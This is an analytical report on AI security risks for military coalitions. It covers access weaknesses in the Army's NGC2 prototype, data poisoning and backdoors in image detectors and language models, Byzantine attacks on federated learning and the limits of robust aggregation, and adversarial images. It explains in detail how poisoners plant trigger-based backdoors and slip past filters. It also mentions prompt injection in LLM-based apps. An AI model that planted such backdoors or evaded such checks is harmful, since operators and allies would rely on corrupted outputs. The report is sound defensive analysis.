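A stolen account can do as much damage as its permissions allow. Lubecke, the Maven programme's head of AI, told AFCEA that if a system relies on an outer wall for security, anyone who gets past it can access everything. The tags on individual pieces of data in NATO's Maven should limit what an ordinary user can do, but they protect less well against a dishonest administrator who can change the rules.

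The US Army discovered in 2025 that an early version of NGC2 had roughly the weakness Lubecke describes. Anduril had received $100 million to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. In an internal memo signed on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, advised treating the prototype as "very high risk".

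The Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo* (Stone, 2025) describes the system's main faults. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, the system did not log what users did, and it hosted outside firms' applications that the Army had not assessed. Stone quotes Chiulli's warning in the memo of an adversary "gaining persistent undetectable access". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes a complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

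For sabotage, the missing log is at least as serious as the risk that most press coverage focused on, which was that the wrong people might read secrets. If someone had changed a label, a setting or a vehicle's position on the map, investigators would have struggled to establish who did it or whether it was deliberate.

According to Collins (2025), the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the service had worked with the developer to prioritise and reduce the vulnerabilities. Stone reports that he said most of the fixes took days or weeks, and that work on one application was continuing. No independent test of these repairs appears to be public. It is to the Army's credit that its internal checks found the faults in a prototype. However, the public learned of them only because journalists obtained the memo, and an ally without a private briefing would have had to read about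 them in the news.

By August 2026, NGC2 had grown to combine more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). The Army had tested it in July at an exercise open to allies (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In October, Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend it to more units (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

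Later that month the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster way to approve vendors' software. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that advanced AI models will soon speed up the security testing. Faster approval should make people less tempted to run unassessed software, one of Chiulli's complaints. But the testing model will also come from a supplier, and anyone who can manipulate the model may be able to get a bad application approved.

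### Applications that users write

In June 2026 Colonel David, the director of NATO's Maven programme, told an AFCEA conference that users had built fewer than 50 new applications and that he expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year. His task force had eight members, and he later told AFCEA that it would double in size. These figures suggest that checking each application closely will become harder, although other parts of NATO may review them too.

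An application that sorts detections for a commander could leave out every launcher in one valley, through malice or a badly written filter, even if the detector and the map work correctly. If the application uses a language model, instructions hidden in a document might have the same effect. An officer who looked through the raw detections would find the missing launchers, but staff write such applications so that nobody has to do this. NATO's security accreditation of June 2026 may include rules for new applications, but the examiners cannot have inspected applications written after that date.

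## How much tampered data does it take to compromise a model?

A saboteur needs a lot of tampered data to make the vehicle detector worse at everything, but may need very little to teach it one hidden exception. A few hundred tampered images could therefore do harm even in a training set of 20,000.

### Why a model can learn a rare exception

Suppose a saboteur adds 250 images of launchers with a yellow square on the roof, all labelled "truck". Training shifts the weights until the yellow square pushes the answer towards "truck". The untampered images do not counteract this shift, because none of them contains a yellow square. The detector still recognises launchers without the square, so it passes ordinary tests.

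A saboteur who only wants a poor detector would have to mislabel images of ordinary launchers. Correctly labelled images counteract the false ones during training, so the damage depends on the share of labels that are false. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training language models on partly corrupted text and comparing them with clean models of the same design. The damage grew as a power of the corrupted share. They also prove that, under the usual smoothness assumptions, it should grow with the square of the share, so a tenth of the corrupted data would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, however, the exponent differed from two and varied with model size and length of training. This kind of damage appears on ordinary inputs, so partners who keep a trustworthy set of test images can measure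 it.

### From road signs to the public internet

*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu and colleagues, made backdoors widely known. They built a classifier of American road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker. The backdoor still did some harm after they retrained the network for another task, so fine-tuning a bought model may not fully remove a backdoor.

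The attacker in *BadNets* controls the training, but in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied what an outsider could do through the public internet. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change the picture after the compilers have looked at it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M in this way for about $60. The collection has roughly 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

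There is less evidence of real attacks. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) is a survey written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies with support from the Israeli defence ministry's research directorate. It calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and cites four cases. Two, the 2023 work and a study of drug-dosing data, are research. In the third, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour in 2016 by talking to it. Only the fourth involves a state. The Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia, and Hershkovitz says developers may later collect it as training data. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show that the material changed a model.

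### The 250-document study

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, for instance 0.1%. That share is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so large models looked safer. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of this assumption to date.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for efficient training, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set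 at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

The hidden behaviour was harmless gibberish, which the model was to produce after a certain keyword. According to Anthropic, this behaviour is easy to measure and can be tested without further training. The team compared the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, of what the models wrote with and without the keyword. If perplexity was more than 50 higher with the keyword, the text was visibly damaged.

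The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected, with a final rise of about 240 in Anthropic's graphs, compared with 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the differences between model sizes nearly disappeared.

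In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues taught an existing model of 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. The same held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset any dilution by clean data.

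The study has limits. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a much simpler task than, say, leaving one unit out of a summary. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any tampered documents into the training data, rather than the number needed. That is less reassuring for a coalition, which invites its partners to contribute data, than for a firm that filters the public internet.

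### Does the number hold for harder behaviours?

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined two of these open points. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

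The backdoor survived the clean training. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was a type of file path that users might well type anyway. With the same trigger, the smallest model ran the command on only 13.1% of prompts. When the trigger was instead a rare string placed inside an unrelated task, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

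With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, the rare string triggered the intended behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts. This figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that teaching a model a harmful and complicated behaviour takes far more poisoned documents than teaching it a simple one.

In fine-tuning, an attack's success can depend on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) held that number fixed and found that success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. A defender who tests with randomly chosen examples may therefore underestimate a saboteur who selects them carefully. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the poisoned share of the data mattered for the hidden attitudes they planted, as 2,000 poisoned items among 5,000 worked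 as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

The figure of 250 is therefore not universal, and the partners cannot use it to work out how many tampered drone images would corrupt their detector. They can still conclude that a large quantity of honest data is not a defence in itself.

### When honest data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, show this in several small models, one of which classifies images and is therefore the closest to the vehicle detector, though far simpler. It reads handwritten digits. The researchers took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all "7". They trained the model on these together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model called 9.8% of them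 a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch it was at most 0.3%. (On the digits 0 to 4 themselves the patch worked almost every time, with or without the clean images.)

The likely explanation is that the poisoned images leave open what the label "7" depends on. It could be the patch, or it could be the shapes of 0 to 4, since the two always appear together. The clean images show the same shapes with other labels, so only the patch is left. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

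L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

In this formula, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. In the corresponding experiment, the poison was meant to make a language model answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. The model did so 0% of the time without the clean examples and 72% with them. The formula is a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why very large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean examples.

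A coalition host might vet one partner's images by training a trial detector on them before admitting them to the pool. The trial could reveal no problem, yet the same images could still plant a backdoor once the other partners' untampered images supply the contrast. The host should therefore also run a trial on the combined data. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify one source before mixing the data, though they have not tested this. In drone images, these features might include the text that each nation's cameras print along the edge. The host could crop out the text and keep the same information in a separate provenance record.

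### A rule that accepts the tampered images

Verma and colleagues, who proposed the data curator, offer a rule for deciding whether to take a partner's data. A state should accept if

Q_n(1 − ν_n) > Q_o(1 − ν_o),

where Q_o is the number of items it already has and ν_o the share of them that is wrong. Q_n and ν_n are the same quantities after pooling and removing duplicates. In words, it should accept if it ends up with more correct items.

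Suppose a state has 10,000 images of its own, of which 2% are wrongly labelled and 9,800 are good. An ally offers another 10,000, with no overlap between the two sets. A saboteur has tampered with 250 of the ally's images, and the other 9,750 are correct. The combined pool would contain 19,550 good images, which is more than 9,800, so under the rule the state accepts the ally's images. The share of wrong images rises only from 2% to 2.25%. If the saboteur had tampered with 5,000 images, the inequality would still hold, with 14,800 good images against 9,800, although Verma and colleagues intend the rule only for small amounts of noise.

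The rule goes wrong because it treats tampering as random noise. It comes from an estimate in which the model's precision is 1 − C·e^(−2Q(1−ν)), where C is a constant that depends on the subject. This expression treats a wrong item as if it were missing from the data. That is reasonable for honest mistakes. A tired analyst might label a launcher as a truck and later label a truck as a launcher, but these errors share no pattern for the detector to learn. The 250 tampered images share a trigger and a false label, so the detector can learn to link the two, and the rule leaves out the harm this does.

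Verma and colleagues do say that partners need protection against deliberately bad data, and they add further tests. The curator can require a minimum level of trust in the source, but an enemy may have penetrated a trusted partner. The curator can also check whether new data are consistent with data it already considers safe, which should catch crude tampering. The last test, of value, is the weakest against sabotage because it measures how much the new data change the model's decisions, but not whether the decisions improve.

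### What can partners do about the data?

Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence reliably prevents poisoning. This holds for defences applied to the data itself, though some are weaker than others.

The cheapest defence is to limit how many images any one source may contribute. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would admit more images as the pool grows. If no labeller may supply more than 100 images, a saboteur who needs 250 has to control at least three labellers. This works better against a lone insider than against a partner government, which employs all its own labellers. It also deprives the coalition of data it needs, because a partner that flies alone over its sector has images that nobody else can replace. Still, the partners should probably start with this limit, because applying it requires them to record who labelled what, and they will need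 that record for any later investigation.

Outlier filters look for items that are unusual compared with their neighbours. *SAGE* (2026) proposes such a filter and compares it with three others on a set of small photographs, 250 of which were poisoned. The average results over 20 runs against one type of attack were as follows.

| Filter | Poisoned images found, out of 250 | All images removed |
|---|---|---|
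| SAGE | 126 | 187 |
| Deep k-NN | 78 | 220 |
| EPIC | 87 | 40,036 |
| Meta-Sift | 13 | 1,000 |

The best filter missed half the poisoned images, and it works only if the defender has already confirmed a few of them. EPIC discarded about 40,000 images to find 87 poisoned ones. For text, Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences against their poison, and none reliably removed it, even though some assumed a defender who knew exactly what to look for. Filtering is harder still in a coalition, because honest images from the only partner operating in the desert will also look like outliers.

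Duplicate labelling by a second person catches false labels directly, but only in the images that person reviews. If a partner's 10,000 images include 250 false labels, reviewers who choose images at random would have to relabel about 6,000 to bring the expected number below 100. Even 100 false labels may still be enough to compromise the model, although 100 documents were too few in the language-model study. The second labeller should work for a different partner, since colleagues may share a superior who wants the false label. Clarke and colleagues also mention backdoors in which the saboteur alters the image but leaves the label correct. Duplicate labelling would miss these because the second labeller would agree with the first.

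Only one of the data-level defences comes with a mathematical guarantee. The partners split the training images into many separate parts, train a detector on each part, and let the detectors vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based on its content, so one added image can change only one detector's vote. Suppose 45 of 50 detectors classify a vehicle as a launcher and 5 classify it as a truck. If 19 of the 45 switched to "truck", "launcher" would still win by 26 votes to 24. The answer is therefore certified against any 19 added images, whatever they show.

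Certifying an answer against 250 added images requires it to win by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 detectors even if they all agree. With a pool of 20,000 images, each detector would train on about 40 and would probably be inaccurate. Splitting the pool into fewer, larger parts would make the detectors more accurate but weaken the guarantee. The partners also have to run every detector on every new image. Starting all the detectors from the same base model would reduce the number of images each one needs, but a backdoor in that model could change every vote at once, and the certificate does not cover that attack.

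The partners could instead train one detector per country and decide by majority vote. A compromised partner would then have one vote, no matter how many images it had tampered with, and the other two could outvote it whenever they agreed. Those two are least likely to agree on vehicles that only the compromised partner has photographed, and those are the vehicles they most need its data for.

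## What can one compromised partner do to a jointly trained model?

Instead of pooling their images, the three peacekeeping partners could train the vehicle detector by federated learning, in which each partner trains on its own images and shares only the resulting weights. A compromised partner would not have to get tampered images past anyone's filter, because the others cannot see its images. It could train on whatever it likes, or skip the training and send whatever weights it chooses.

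### One round of training

In each round, a server hosted by one of the partners combines everyone's weights into a joint model and sends it back for further training. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

w_new = α_1·w_1 + α_2·w_2 + … + α_n·w_n

Here n is the number of partners, w_1 is the set of weights from the first partner, and the α's are shares that add up to 1. The server may give all partners the same share or give more to those with more data. In the second case, partners with 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 images would have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The server cannot verify these counts, so if the third partner claimed to have 16,000 images, its share would rise to 0.5.

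Tampering is easier to follow in the updates, which are the changes each partner made to the weights during the round. Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old weights gives the same model as averaging the partners' new weights.

### Why a plain average cannot withstand one bad partner

Suppose that for one weight the two honest partners send updates of 1.0 and 1.2, and the compromised partner sends 100. If the three updates count equally, the average is 34.1, far from either honest update.

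Giving the partners' updates different shares of the average would not solve the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of the updates withstands even one participant that can send anything it likes. (Computer scientists call such a participant Byzantine, whether it is hostile or just broken.) In the proof, the attacker subtracts what the others have sent and adds whatever produces the result it wants. To make the average of the three updates −5, for example, it would send −17.2, because 1.0 + 1.2 − 17.2 = −15. With a smaller share, the attacker would just have to send a larger number. A share of zero would work, but the server would first have to know whom to exclude.

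The proof assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's updates, which a real partner might have to guess. Very large updates are also easy to notice. In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), doubling the compromised updates made the joint language model collapse and repeat "2024" over and over. This would suit a saboteur who wants to stop the project, but one who wants the partners to trust and use the resulting detector has to send smaller updates.

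### Medians and trimmed means

For each weight, the server could take the median (the middle value) of the updates. The median of 1.0, 1.2 and 100 is 1.2, and it would still be 1.2 if the compromised partner sent a million instead of 100. Blanchard and colleagues note that as long as fewer than half the participants are compromised, the median always lies between values that honest participants sent.

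A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If five partners send 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 5.0 and 100, the median is 1.4, while a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end is about 2.5. The trimmed mean uses more of what the partners have learned, but somebody has to decide in advance how many values to drop at each end, and it fails if more compromised partners than that send extreme values on the same side. With three partners, the two methods give the same result, because dropping one value at each end leaves only the median.

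Both rules can discard honest updates. Suppose the honest updates are 1.0, from a partner whose sector is all desert, and 5.0, from a partner in a forest. The compromised partner sends 5.2. The median is 5.0, so the desert partner's update has no effect on this weight, even though none of the three numbers looks odd. The two honest updates alone average 3.0. A plain average of all three gives 3.7, which is closer to 3.0 than the median is.

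### How many partners does Krum need?

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which compares whole updates rather than one weight at a time. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of partners and f is the number of compromised partners that the rule should withstand. It then adopts in full the one update with the smallest total. The total leaves out distant updates because otherwise two compromised partners could cooperate. One would send an extreme update to drag the centre of the group towards it, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which the server would adopt.

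Krum requires at least 2f + 3 partners to tolerate f compromised ones, so it tolerates none among three, one among five, and fourteen among NATO's thirty-two. With three partners and f = 1, Krum compares each update with zero neighbours, so all three updates tie.

The proof that Krum can withstand fourteen compromised partners out of thirty-two also requires the honest updates to resemble one another. By Blanchard and colleagues' formula, a typical honest update may differ from the ideal one by at most about 24% of the ideal update's length if Krum is to withstand one compromised partner among five, and by about 1.7% for fourteen among thirty-two. Allies who photograph different terrain with different cameras would probably exceed these limits. Krum may still work in that case, but the proof no longer covers it.

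The proof also assumes that the server is reliable. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies backdoors planted by whoever runs the aggregation. No rule that the server applies can protect the partners from whoever runs the server.

### When honest partners differ

A strange update may come from a saboteur or from the only partner that has seen a rare type of launcher, and the server cannot always tell which. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this observation into a theorem. For any training method, there are cases in which the remaining error is at least of the order of

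δ·ζ²

where δ is the compromised share of the participants and ζ² measures how much the honest participants' updates differ because of their data. (The error here is the squared slope of the honest participants' combined loss, which would be zero for a fully trained model.) Longer training does not reduce this minimum.

Both factors tend to be large in a coalition. One compromised partner is a third of a three-member mission but a thirty-second of NATO, so with equally varied data the minimum error is about ten times as high in the small mission. The data vary because each partner covers its own sector. *FederatedFactory* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which each organisation holds examples of only one class. If one partner had examples only of tanks, another only of trucks and the third only of cars, ordinary federated training would fail even without sabotage.

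Karimireddy and colleagues tested several rules on handwritten digits and gave each participant only some of the digits. The first column of results below comes from a test with 20 participants, all honest, in which some digits were much more common than others. In the other two columns, 5 of 25 participants were compromised and copied the updates of one honest participant.

| Rule | Accuracy, all honest | Accuracy, 5 of 25 compromised | The same, after averaging in pairs |
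|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median of each weight | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

(The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.)

Even with no attacker, using the median lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, because the joint model learned only the two or three most common digits. In the second test, no filter could have caught the compromised participants, because they sent only copies of honest updates. These copies made one participant's experience look like the majority's. The plain average did best here only because this attack targets the rules meant to replace it. An attacker facing a plain average would instead use the method in Blanchard and colleagues' proof.

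The last column shows a remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues call bucketing. The server sorts the updates into random pairs, averages each pair, and applies the rule to the averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates do. However, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that one compromised update corrupts its whole group's average, so in the worst case pairing doubles the compromised share. In NATO, the share would rise from one in thirty-two to one in sixteen. Five partners would form three groups, and Krum cannot handle one compromised group in three. Three partners would form two groups, and the server could not tell which one was compromised.

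Centred clipping looks more promising for a small coalition. The server starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, and caps each update's distance from it before averaging. With a guess of 3.0 and a cap of 3, updates of 1.0, 5.0 and 5.2 give 3.7, the same as the plain average, so the desert partner still counts. If the compromised partner sends 100 instead of 5.2, the result is 4.0 rather than 35.3. The proof for this rule covers a compromised share of up to 10%, which means at least ten partners for every compromised one. In the experiment, the rule also held up at 20%. Somebody also has to choose the cap, and the right value depends on how much the honest partners differ.

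The theorem has an exception for models with enough weights to fit all the honest partners' data at once. As such a model trains, the honest partners' updates shrink and become more alike, so tampering begins to stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues think that most realistic models meet this condition, but their guarantee still requires the differences between honest updates to be small, and smaller still when more of the partners are compromised. A large vehicle detector might qualify, but not if two armies label the same vehicle differently, because no model can fit both labels. Agreeing on labels would therefore make joint training safer as well as more accurate.

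### Why backdoors pass these rules

All these rules protect the model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. Karimireddy and colleagues say they study overall accuracy, and they describe backdoors in varied data as an open problem.

A compromised partner that wants the model to miss launchers with a yellow square on the roof would train mostly on its real images and add some of launchers with the square, labelled "truck". Its update then resembles an honest one in size and direction, with a small extra change that trains the backdoor. Clipping does not remove this change, because the update stays below the cap.

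The median restricts the attacker less than its guarantee suggests. With three partners, the compromised partner's update for a weight becomes the median whenever it lies between the other two. If the honest updates are 1.0 and 1.4, the attacker can choose any value in between and the server will adopt it. Over millions of weights and dozens of rounds, this gives the attacker a lot of influence over the model.

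The extra push also fades during training. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) tracked it over 100 rounds and found that it rose quickly and then declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, further training on it changes the model little, and the affected participants' updates look like everyone else's. Partners who start inspecting updates halfway through may therefore find nothing, so the server should keep the early ones for inspection.

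### Experiments with language models

Chen et al. and Zhao et al. each simulated ten participants jointly fine-tuning language models with about 7 billion weights. To reduce computation, the participants trained only a small set of added weights.

Chen and colleagues compromised up to four of the ten participants and poisoned half of their data. In one task, the trigger was meant to make the model answer with an insult. When updates were combined by plain averaging, a Llama 2 model did so on 44% to 92% of prompts that contained the trigger, depending on the type of trigger. Using the geometric median instead did not stop the attack, which still succeeded on 47% to 91% of these prompts. Adding enough random noise to the updates stopped every backdoor, but the model then wrote nonsense.

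The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that many filters assume honest updates resemble a common pattern. In the insult task, two filters of roughly this kind caught on average only 16% and 23% of the compromised participants and rejected about half of the honest ones. Rejecting honest participants can strengthen a backdoor, because it removes the clean updates that dilute it. Chen and colleagues propose a method that instead looks for unusually similar updates, which compromised participants may produce because they share a goal. It caught 95.5% of the compromised participants and rejected only 2.3% of the honest ones.

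The method works much less well against a lone saboteur, who has no accomplice to resemble. With one compromised participant in ten, it caught the culprit only 30% to 40% of the time. The lone saboteur also achieved less. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on about 10% of prompts on average, though on 37% with the most effective type of trigger. Chen and colleagues conclude that attackers have to trade stealth against effectiveness.

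These models were poor even at their ordinary task. Their perplexity was about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with the new method, and a usable model would score far lower. The experiments therefore give little idea of how much the defence would reduce a good model's performance.

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, every participant was honest, but some of their data was poisoned without their knowledge. When 10% of the training data was poisoned and the poisoned data was spread over all ten participants, the backdoor worked on 93% to 99.5% of prompts. With 2% poisoned, it still worked on more than 70%. One of the triggers was the word "Firstly". When only one participant in ten had poisoned data, the backdoor's success rate was below 1%, but with four in ten it exceeded 60%.

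In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum and FreqFed kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected. They lowered accuracy by one to two percentage points. FreqFed was one of the two filters that had failed in Chen and colleagues' tests. It may have done so much better in this study because all participants had similar data, whereas Chen and colleagues varied the data, which the theory predicts makes filtering harder. This is only a likely explanation, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

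Both defences failed once most participants were affected. A coalition could reach that point without any disloyal members if most partners downloaded the same poisoned public dataset or hired the same compromised labelling contractor. Krum would then probably treat a partner with clean data as the outlier.

A single compromised participant in ten had little effect, which is reassuring for NATO, where one ally is an even smaller share. In a mission of three, one partner is a third of the total, so the experiments with three or four compromised participants in ten are more relevant. Larger shares can also do visible damage. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious participants taught a joint model to refuse requests related to certain groups, and the model's general helpfulness and safety began to decline when 20% of the participants were malicious. Partners who track such scores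 might notice that something is wrong, but they could not tell from the scores who is responsible.

### Secrecy also hides tampering

Updates can reveal something about the images behind them, so partners may not want the server's host to see individual updates. Secure aggregation hides them by adding random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed. Suppose partners A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 100. A and B agree on a secret number, 40, which A adds to its update and B subtracts from its own. A and C do the same with 13, and B and C with 25.

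| Partner | True update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 + 40 + 13 = 54.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 − 40 + 25 = −13.8 |
| C | 100 | 100 − 13 − 25 = 62.0 |
| Sum | 102.2 | 102.2 |

The server can still compute the average, 34.1, but it can no longer tell that C sent an absurd number. The median of the masked numbers is 54.0, which is meaningless. According to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026), robust rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean generally assume that the server can see the updates roughly as the participants made them.

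Researchers have proposed several ways to keep some of the secrecy and some of the inspection. Each has a drawback for a small coalition.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) evaluates only the combined model. The participants score it on their own data, and the server uses these scores to adjust the reputations of those who contributed to the previous round. This should catch sabotage that makes the model worse in general, but a backdoor does not affect the scores because nobody's test images contain the trigger.

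Group testing combines the updates in overlapping groups to find the member that the bad groups have in common. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes it as a way to identify culprits while preserving privacy. With three partners, it would destroy that privacy. If their updates are A, B and C, a server that sees the sums A + B, A + C and B + C can add the first two, subtract the third and halve the result to get A exactly. Even without group testing, secure aggregation protects little in a group this small, since any two partners can pool their own updates and work out the third partner's from the joint result.

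Other systems check each update against reference data held by the server. *GuardFed* (2025) describes this approach as more resilient than the older statistical rules. In a coalition, the host would have to supply the data, so a host with forest images might reject honest updates from a partner in the desert. *SLVR* (2025) instead checks updates against the participants' own private data, and uses cryptography to keep both secret. That avoids relying on the host's data, but a check based on clean images will probably miss a backdoor too. Partners could also use attested hardware, which lets a machine prove what software it is running.

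Three partners who trust each other enough to conduct a mission together should probably let each other see their model updates. They would lose little secrecy, because secure aggregation can hardly provide any in so small a group, and they would gain a record that investigators could examine later. A coalition of thirty-two would lose more secrecy and could reasonably decide otherwise.

### Does any coalition train this way?

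The published work on coalitions consists of research and proposals. The fusion server that Verma and colleagues described in 2019 was a research system, and they listed problems to solve before coalitions could use it. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) proposes that allied nations train language models jointly and discusses the threats. Neither reports that a coalition has trained a model this way for operations. Civilian experience is also of limited help. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) notes that the best-known systems in regular use link large numbers of personal devices, and that joint training among a few organisations has received less attention.

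A coalition that sets up such a system should closely check the instructions the server sends to partners. In Verma and colleagues' design, each partner sends the server a statistical description of its data, and the server sends back instructions for converting files and renaming labels. Each partner keeps its own images, but whoever controls the server can still cause every partner to mislabel them.

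Verma and colleagues also describe an alternative to merging everything into one model. Three partners whose data partly overlap could keep their own detectors, merge two detectors for conditions that only those two partners have covered, and merge all three for conditions they have in common. Software then picks a detector for each new image. The method needs clear boundaries between conditions, which are hard to draw for raw images, although dividing them by the sector a drone flew over might work. A compromised partner would completely control detections in conditions that only it has covered, have some influence where its data overlap with the others', and have none elsewhere.

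## How can a sound model be misled while it is in use?

An opponent can mislead a coalition's model by changing its inputs, even if the model was trained on flawless data and its weights were perfectly guarded. The opponent might disguise a launcher to fool a vehicle detector, plant a false report in a database that the platform searches, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will summarise. These attacks leave the model's file unchanged, so inspecting the file would not reveal them.

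### Images built to fool a detector

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, and it can work even if nobody has tampered with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) describes how a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car speed through a stop sign. The sticker in *BadNets*, by contrast, worked because someone had tampered with the network's training.

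Some arithmetic shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose a simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a launcher scores 60. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight, each by one step. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01, but 10,000 of them lower it by 100, to −40. The detector now misses the launcher, although a person would see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 1. Real detectors are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way.

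An opponent in the field usually cannot edit the partners' digital images. It has to paint or cover the vehicle instead, which is much harder because the pattern must work from several angles, in changing light and through different cameras. But Alhajjar points out that armed forces most want AI in enemy-controlled areas, where the enemy also has the most control over the surroundings.

A decoy does the reverse by making the detector report a launcher that does not exist. Armies used dummy vehicles long before AI, but a detector may be easier to fool than an analyst, who might notice that the supposed launcher has left no tracks in the mud. Spoofing a sensor can mislead the system even when the detector is right. If someone broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, a drone may photograph a real launcher but record its position with an error of five kilometres.

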